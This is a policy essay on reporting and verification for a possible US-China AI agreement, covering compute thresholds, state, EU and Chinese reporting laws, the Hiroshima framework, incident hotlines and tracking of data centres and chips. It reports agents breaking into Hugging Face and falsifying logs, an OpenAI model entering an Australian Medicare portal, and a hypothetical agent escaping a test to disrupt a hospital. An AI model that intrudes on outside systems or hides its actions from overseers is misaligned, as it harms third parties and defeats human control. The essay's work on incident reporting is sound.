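Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The range was five to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the yearly improvement had risen to about four times.

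| Improvement per year | Computation for the same capability after two years | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days |
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 18 days |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 10 days |

A government that wants to hear about every model capable of, say, helping with a biological weapon should lower the threshold every year. If it wants to hear only about the newest and strongest models, it should raise the threshold instead, because at the present rate the largest runs will be sixteen times larger in two years. In this example, the threshold would then need to be about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

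No single threshold can serve both purposes for long. Since the example agreement is mainly meant to avoid surprise at the frontier, its parties might accept a rising threshold for full declarations and checks. They could add a lower threshold above which a developer sends only a notice. The lower threshold would bring in many more companies each year, so the notice would have to be very short.

### Later training and computation in use

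The threshold has to apply to all of a model's training, including the rounds that follow the original run. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the 10^26 limit covers the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training on the model's own successful attempts) or other material changes by the developer. A model that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP in its original run and then went through two further rounds of 2 × 10^25 each would cross the limit during the second round. The EU AI Act's explanatory text also counts computation used to generate artificial training data.

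This works well for a law that applies when a company releases a model. An agreement on advance notice needs an additional rule, because a developer may not know at the start how many rounds there will be. The simplest would require a declaration before any round likely to take the running total over the threshold.

The total computation used to train a model, even when correctly declared, can be a poor guide to what the model can do. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues examined improvements made after the original training. Most raised performance on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Declarations might therefore have to include major changes in what a model can do, even if those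 changes took little computation.

Computation used to run models creates a larger gap. Many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so the same weights become more capable on more chips. The cluster of 100,000 chips performs 10^26 operations every 29 days whether it is training a model or running one. Each month, a company could use as much computation as a frontier training run on AI systems that do research, and the example agreement would not require it to declare anything. Scher and Thiergart consider the size of the original training run only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may eventually have to focus on later training or on use. They also consider use hard to monitor, since someone would have to know about every running copy of a model.

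### AI that does AI research

A government worried about sudden progress would particularly want to know how much of a rival company's research its own AI systems are doing. Fist and colleagues suggest disclosing five kinds of information:

- the science behind general AI progress
- how well AI performs particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
- how each company manages the risks of automation, including any incidents
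- the documents that describe the values and principles a model is trained to follow

They would leave most of this to voluntary publication and limit legal duties on public disclosure to information about managing risk. They think the most sensitive facts should perhaps be shared only with the US government. They defend openness by arguing that frontier developers in both the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. That argument is persuasive for industry-wide trends but less so for a single company's progress. There, they argue that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy, except for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

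Two bills in the US Congress cover parts of this list. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, and send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of that use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Both bills would inform the US government, but neither proposes sharing the information with the Chinese government.

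Going further is difficult because automation is hard to measure. If one company reports that AI writes 70% of its code and another that AI directs 15% of its projects, the two might be equally automated. A company can also raise either figure without making faster progress, for example if its AI writes a lot of unimportant code. States would probably do better to begin with factual questions: whether AI systems can start large experiments without a person's approval, how much computing power those experiments receive, and who can stop them. States would learn less about the speed of progress, but they could compare the answers more easily, and an inspector could check at least some of them against a company's records.

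### Triggers other than computation

California's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The law lists what the department must consider: companies should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether a definition applies to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. These are good standards for an international trigger too, and computation meets them fairly well despite its faults.

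A capability trigger comes closest to what governments care about. It could cover, for instance, any model able to give a beginner expert help with a nerve agent. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so this trigger cannot provide notice before training. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Capability works better as a reason to require a further report if testing shows that a small model is unexpectedly dangerous.

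Spending is easier to predict. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover any model that used more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million in computation. The two limits are close at current prices. The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, so at an assumed $2 an hour it costs $139 million. If the price fell to $1, $100 million would pay for a run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Spending is also hard to compare between countries, especially where the state provides cheap electricity or owns the chips.

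New York replaced its computation-based test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California, New York and Illinois now all reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A revenue test spares small companies paperwork and is easy to check. It would be a bad test for a treaty, because it would miss well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, which have little revenue, and military projects, which have none.

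### What developers already have to report

The closest existing law to the example agreement is the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's explanatory text, companies can usually know this before training ends because they plan large runs and reserve computing power ahead of time. The Act thus already requires something like advance notice, at a tenth of the example agreement's threshold. It applies to models placed on the European market, and providers notify the Commission, not other governments.

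The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including the risk assessment and test results, by the time it releases the model. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The three American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and share most of their definitions. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also publish and follow a general framework for managing these risks. None of the laws requires the company to disclose how many chips it used, how much computation it performed beyond the threshold, or what it plans to train next. A foreign government relying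 on the published reports would learn about a model at roughly the same time as customers.

The duty to report on internal use starts earlier. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the office that receives them to pass them to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government but does not mention these summaries.

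| Law | Who must report | Before or during training | At release | Internal use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice on learning that a model will cross the threshold | Risk assessment and test results to the AI Office, under the code | No separate regular report | The AI Office can request documents and evaluate models |
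| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Public report with summaries | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Statement of owners and contacts | As in California | As in California | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Disclosure statement | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | As in California | Yearly audit from 2028 |
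| Chinese rules | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | None | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Exempt | Regulators can inspect data and algorithms |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it also takes effect in January 2027, although many of its duties begin a year later. The laws also differ in how fast companies must report incidents.

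Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the most significant difference between the three. In the version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can read unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require them to read these on its premises and forbid copying. It must then publish the auditors' report, again with redactions. The audit tests whether a company met its legal duties, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

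New York might be able to extend its rules without another vote. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the financial regulator in charge may consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A requirement to give notice of large training runs might qualify, though companies would presumably contest it.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require security assessments and algorithm registration for services to the public that could influence opinion. The measures set no computation threshold. Under a supporting technical standard issued in 2024, providers test a model with at least 2,000 questions, largely about prohibited or harmful content. Because the measures cover only services to the public, regulators get no routine notice of a large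 internal training run. Both China and the United States would need new domestic reporting requirements if they signed the example agreement.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries already have an international reporting form for AI companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which recommends 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to track companies' progress on these actions, and the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025.

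The original form had seven parts, which CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (ways of showing that AI made a picture or text), safety research, and advancing human and global interests. Companies answer in their own words and are supposed to update their reports each year. A second version, launched in May 2026, covers AI agents and has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them, or only use them (OECD, 2026).

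The OECD's register lists 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026 by the end of November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, and Cohere joined them in 2026. Google filed in 2025 and appears to have filed again in 2026. Meta and xAI have never filed. More than 50 organisations promised in May to use the new form, and about 20 had done so six months later. Mistral and Amazon were among those that had not, although Amazon had filed the year before.

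No Chinese developer has filed either. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, the framework accepts only organisations from OECD and related countries, which may be enough to explain this. The filers include the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. This breadth suits a framework meant to spread good habits, but one report from Meta or DeepSeek would be more useful to an agreement about frontier AI than ten from companies that only use other developers' models.

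The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes only limited checks on reports. Staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. They may remove an organisation from the list if its report proves inaccurate or if it fails to file for more than a year. The OECD publishes every report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential material, so the reports omit most of what a rival government would want to know.

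These reports get some central analysis, unlike the yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention. The OECD studied submissions from 20 organisations in 2025 and planned another review of those received by September 2026. OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, such as attacking their own systems and using AI tools to examine how models behave. It also found that the risks that concerned them and their methods of identifying risks both varied widely. Since the analysis relied on the organisations' own accounts, it is better evidence of what they wanted to describe than of what they did.

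*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study, examines the first round using the filings, surveys and interviews. It describes the framework as potentially important because companies can learn from each other's practices and business customers can compare suppliers. Comparison is difficult, perhaps because the filings vary so much in length. The study's list of submissions shows that Abeja, a Japanese company, filed 10 pages, Hitachi 18 and Amazon 23. Filing seems to have helped the companies themselves. Participants reported better internal coordination, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Compiling the biological weapons forms similarly makes ministries talk to each other.

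Free-form answers have another weakness. If companies can choose which risks to report, many will probably choose familiar ones. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Almost no company of any kind mentioned dangerous capabilities. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions. Saeri and colleagues recommend giving every company a standard set of risks to report on, with additions that depend on its role.

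### A common form

A form for the example agreement could borrow most of its parts from existing rules and frameworks. It could take the timing of notice from the EU's rule and the method for adding up later training from California's definition. Machine-readable summaries like Illinois's would let officials compare hundreds of entries without reading long essays. New York requires large developers to name three people who will answer official questions, which could save days when an entry looks wrong. From the Hiroshima framework, the form could take separate questions for different kinds of company and a signed statement that the answers are accurate.

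The redaction rule may be the most useful part of the American laws to copy. A company may withhold trade secrets, security details or information that affects national security, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, say what kind of information it withheld and why. Under an agreement between rivals, an inspector could later ask to see the original. Both governments would need to agree on what each could withhold on national security grounds, because that exception could otherwise cover nearly everything of interest.

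Here is how one declaration might look, with invented entries:

| Question | Example answer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Who is training the model, and where? | Company A, at two listed sites | 30 days before the run |
| How much computation will it use in total? | 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 30 days before, with an update if the band changes |
| When will the run start and end? | March to May | 30 days before, with an update if it moves by over two weeks |
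| Did agreed tests find a dangerous capability? | Computer attacks: above the agreed level. Biological weapons: below it | Before release or extensive internal use |
| Can the model start large experiments without a person's approval? | No | Before internal use, then every three months |
| What has the company withheld? | Details of network security, to prevent theft | With each entry |

The other government would see this form, while the company's chip count, exact efficiency and training methods would stay with its own regulator. The public could receive a shorter version after release. A company needs most of the information on the form for its own planning, so filling it in should cost little compared with the run.

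A checker can also test the first three answers against each other. If Company A's listed sites have 100,000 chips in total, a run of 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP should occupy them for about one to three months, which fits the declared dates. If the sites had only 5,000 chips, even 1 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than a year and a half, and officials would have good reason to ask where the rest of the computation would happen. A consistent form can still be false, so officials would need other methods to prove what the chips did.

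## Warning other governments of AI incidents

Incident warnings are more urgent than declarations, which describe work that a company is planning or has finished. They are also the closest to operating of the arrangements that the United States and China might make for AI. The two governments have agreed to them in principle, and they give neither government access to the other's data centres. By early December 2026, however, neither had announced that a warning channel was working.

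### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed the idea at trade talks shortly before the presidents met in Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

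The negotiators had run short of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. They planned to take up the details in November. In the article's view, they need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.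 According to To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*, people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the channel was not yet operating and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, but did not explain the delay.

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether they held it. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents' understanding about military decisions did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Their meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised round, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round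 as set for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives the date as 27 November.

Neither government appears to have published anything about a meeting that day, though they do publicize some meetings. China's commerce ministry, for example, announced the first meeting of a new US-China Board of Trade six days after it took place, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

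The September AI talks took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This puts AI on the agenda of officials who meet often. But a warning channel matters most when relations are bad, and a trade dispute could interrupt the talks meant to set it up. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Encouragingly, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips.

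### From detection to a closed case

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on accidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as a hospital shutdown. Several people would have to act before Beijing received a useful warning.

The company has to notice what happened. It must choose which of an agent's actions to record and how often someone reads the records. If nobody reads them over a weekend, the hospital will probably discover the attack first.

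The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. The existing Western laws differ in their deadlines and in what starts the clock:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company learns of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
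| California SB 53 | The company discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the specific deadlines. A short deadline achieves little if the definition of an incident is narrow. California's definition mostly covers events that have killed or injured someone or caused a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the hospital's patients came to no harm, the company could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

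Next, the government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Health officials have a tool for this kind of decision. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, a government asks four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
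- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations give governments four questions for deciding whether to report a health event: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of it spreading internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of it leading to restrictions on international travel or trade. Governments have 48 hours to assess the event. If the answer to at least two questions is yes, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Similar questions would suit AI incidents because officials can often answer them before anyone knows the cause.

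Answering a warning requires both knowledge of the subject and the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has a body with both. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing frontier models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has political authority but few staff working on AI. In China, responsibility is similarly scattered among ministries, regulators and security agencies. A response would probably be delayed while agencies argued over who decides. Asia Society attributes the end of the 2024 Geneva channel largely to its reliance on general diplomats and White House staff.

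The warning also has to be useful without explaining how the model works. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China belong, is a good guide to what to include. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, once a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention that September. It sets no deadline in hours, but it requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. The government must then supply details such as the likely cause and the protective measures it is taking.

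A government warning others of an AI incident should tell them when the attack began, which systems the AI agents reached, whether the agents have stopped, and what traces a victim should look for. It should also list what it does not yet know, since waiting for a complete account would make the warning late. Reporting only that an incident has occurred will cause alarm without helping anyone.

The new channel needs someone at the other end to answer. People have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links. Text gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested the link every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship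 and were not joining the war.

That message helped because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing. A government reporting an AI accident may not know how many agents are still running or where they are. A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI would need a staffed desk on each side, required to acknowledge every message within, say, an hour, even if a proper answer takes longer.

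To close the case, the government that sent the alert should confirm that the agents have stopped and explain what caused the incident and what the company has changed. The EU code asks companies for a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, and governments could send each other a shorter version. Without this follow-up, the other government knows only that it has a reason to worry. If it rejects the explanation, the case becomes a suspected breach and needs a different procedure.

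### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

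The other incident happened earlier, in June, but took longer to emerge. An OpenAI model, also in internal training and testing, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, at least two months later. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

These cases are a good test for a list of triggers. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan's version depends on serious harm, while the American proposal in September referred to threats to national security. Officials could also adapt the health questions, asking whether an incident's effect is serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, and whether the incident could affect another country or be mistaken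 by a foreign government for a deliberate attack.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent in the United States or China | Yes | No, because the portal is Australian |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No |
| Threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable |
| Yes to at least two of the four adapted questions | Yes | Yes |

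A trigger based on harm would probably have missed both incidents, though they were the sort of surprise that governments want to hear about. The Medicare case gets three yeses on the adapted test without any evidence of harm to patients. But a test this broad would also catch many unimportant incidents, because AI agents now do a lot of unexpected things across borders. If a desk received two notices a week and only one in fifty mattered, its staff would soon stop reading them carefully. Governments could send most notices in a weekly written summary and keep urgent alerts for ongoing incidents and those that another government might mistake for an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

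The next table applies the three deadlines to both cases. It assumes that the government then takes the full three days the health rules allow to assess an event and pass it on. It also assumes that OpenAI knew about the Medicare access by 30 June, which may not be true. The deadlines are included only for comparison, since New York's law was not yet in force and it is doubtful that California's definition covers either case.

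| Deadline for the company | Hugging Face: company reports by | Other governments hear by | Medicare: company reports by | Australia hears by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 26 July | 3 July | 6 July |
| 5 days (EU code) | 25 July | 28 July | 5 July | 8 July |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 7 August | 15 July | 18 July |

None of these warnings would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it had ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. The delay was in detection, so faster reporting would not have helped. A warning in late July could still have been useful. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish models on Hugging Face, would have known what traces to look for in their own accounts. Officials in Beijing would also have heard from Washington that the attack was an accident. In an article quoted by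 The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was an accident.

A prompt report about Medicare might have changed more. Australian officials could have closed the gap in the portal and examined its records soon after the access. Under the two shorter deadlines, they would also have heard about the access before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI and its regulators would have had an early sign that agents in training could reach outside systems, though nobody can know whether they would have acted on it in time. If OpenAI discovered the access only in September, a deadline that starts at discovery would have made no difference.

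The US-China channel would not have helped Australia. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry prefers the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Other countries can act before the two powers settle this. A rule requiring companies to tell the owner of any system their agents enter, as soon as they learn of it, would have covered Australia without a treaty.

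### Why a government might stay silent

The Chernobyl accident was embarrassing, which gave the Soviet government an obvious reason to say nothing about it. A government whose leading AI company loses control of its agents would also face blame, and perhaps claims for damages. The agreement could provide that a warning is not an admission of fault. Companies need similar protection, or they will be slow to tell their own governments. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

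A government can also be penalized for warning others. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The health regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but nobody could make governments lift the bans. China might fear that an honest warning, like an honest declaration, would lead Washington to tighten its chip controls. A promise not to use warnings this way would be just as hard to check, so how governments responded to the first few warnings would probably matter more than the wording of the agreement.

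An account of how agents escaped may also reveal a weakness that others could exploit, or an ability that the government would rather keep secret. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. EconoTimes reports a similar view from Chan, who thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. The two sides' interests conflict less than they appear to, since a hospital that has to clean its computers needs to know which files to check, not how the model was trained.

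A government could abuse the channel by sending a false alarm to see how its rival reacts, or by describing a deliberate intrusion as an accident. No wording will prevent this, but the receiving government can limit the damage by checking each message against its own evidence and keeping its defences up meanwhile. Regular test messages and routine notices about small incidents would also help, because staff on each side would learn what messages normally look like before they had to judge an unusual one.

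Yuyuan Tantian's proposal to attach consequences to a failure to report has some appeal, since neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations impose penalties. But a penalty deters governments from staying silent only if they are likely to be found out, and it may discourage late reports that would still be useful. The health regulations take a gentler approach by letting the WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources and requiring governments to give a first reply to its questions within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from an online notice. It asked China about them the next day and received an official reply on 3 January, which was later than the rules allow, but it was able to ask without waiting for China to report the cases.

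An AI agreement could likewise let either government ask about a suspicious intrusion and expect a quick reply. Victims of AI agents could be the first to reveal an incident, as the Swedish plant was in 1986 and as Hugging Face was when it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If an incident stays inside the company's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it, so other governments would depend on the company's records or on an employee willing to speak.

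## Finding and counting the computers

A government that receives a rival's declaration of chips and data centres can start checking it without the rival's permission. A frontier data centre covers a lot of ground, uses as much electricity as a small city and has to get rid of the heat, which means much of the evidence is outdoors. To count the chips inside, outsiders need either good records of where chips went or the host country's help.

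### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. They look for three features in satellite images: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size, by contrast, mostly has trucks and loading areas around its edges.

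The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, because the amount of heat a site can remove indicates how much power its computers can use:

> power for computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Using the formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for the building, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch then estimates the number of chips by dividing the power by the amount that one chip and its supporting equipment use. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

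Other documents help to correct these estimates. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits that list the generators. Companies sometimes publish a site's power or chip count. Their accounts can also be used to estimate the most they could have built, since Epoch puts the cost of computing equipment at about $38 billion per gigawatt. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building.

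Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW for a site, the site probably uses between 70 and 140 MW. Larger errors happen when researchers misidentify equipment. Epoch's researchers first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

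Errors of this size matter little for an agreement once officials know about a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site uses 237 MW and has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips. If its true computing power were lower by a factor of 1.4, the site could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, so it would still belong on the list. Outsiders know less about who uses the site. Epoch names Google DeepMind but marks this as speculative.

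Unknown sites are a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest would be easy to find, because the database mostly covers the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. But Epoch warns that the many data centres smaller than 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities.

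That is too coarse for the example agreement. A site with 30,000 H100-class chips could finish a declarable run in 14 weeks, and at Omaha's ratio of computing power to electricity it would need only about 36 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site using them could need even less power.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. The Federation replies that images are still good evidence of construction and rough capacity. In its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images did not always match the companies' announcements. The images are also cheap, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Both sides seem right. Satellites are a good way to test whether a declared 500 MW campus exists,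 but they can't easily show that a country has no undeclared 40 MW site.

China can probably check American data centres more easily than the United States can check Chinese ones, because local governments in the United States often put permits online, while practice elsewhere varies. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site is running, but neither government is likely to let the other fly drones over its data centres.

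### Following the chips

Few companies besides TSMC can make the most advanced chips for data centres. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using figures from Stanford's AI Index, attributes 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to three American suppliers: Nvidia (67%), Google (18%) and Amazon (11%). Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so Nvidia's sales records would be the most useful single source for tracing chips that change hands.

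Even without those records, journalists have traced large shipments. ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation based on thousands of shipment records, corporate documents and contracts. It found that the Chinese company Inspur had supplied at least $5.6 billion of American AI technology to China between April 2024 and February 2026, despite being on a US blacklist. American officials have also secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

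Trade records are more useful for spotting suspicious routes than for counting chips. A subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States, imported about $4.6 billion of goods from a server supplier in a year. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* notes that this figure does not show how many restricted chips, if any, reached Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The records also tend to surface months or years after the chips have moved, too late to warn of a training run.

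### A register, inspectors and cameras

With the suppliers' cooperation, governments could replace this detective work with a *chip register*. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory. Owners would report every sale, move and repair, and the entry would close only when someone confirmed that the chip had been scrapped. The two governments might exchange totals for each site and each keep its full list at home, where an inspector could consult it.

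A chip register would need only ordinary software, and manufacturers already know what they make. But rival states share no such register, and a complete one would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is. The register would also be only as accurate as its opening inventory. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation.

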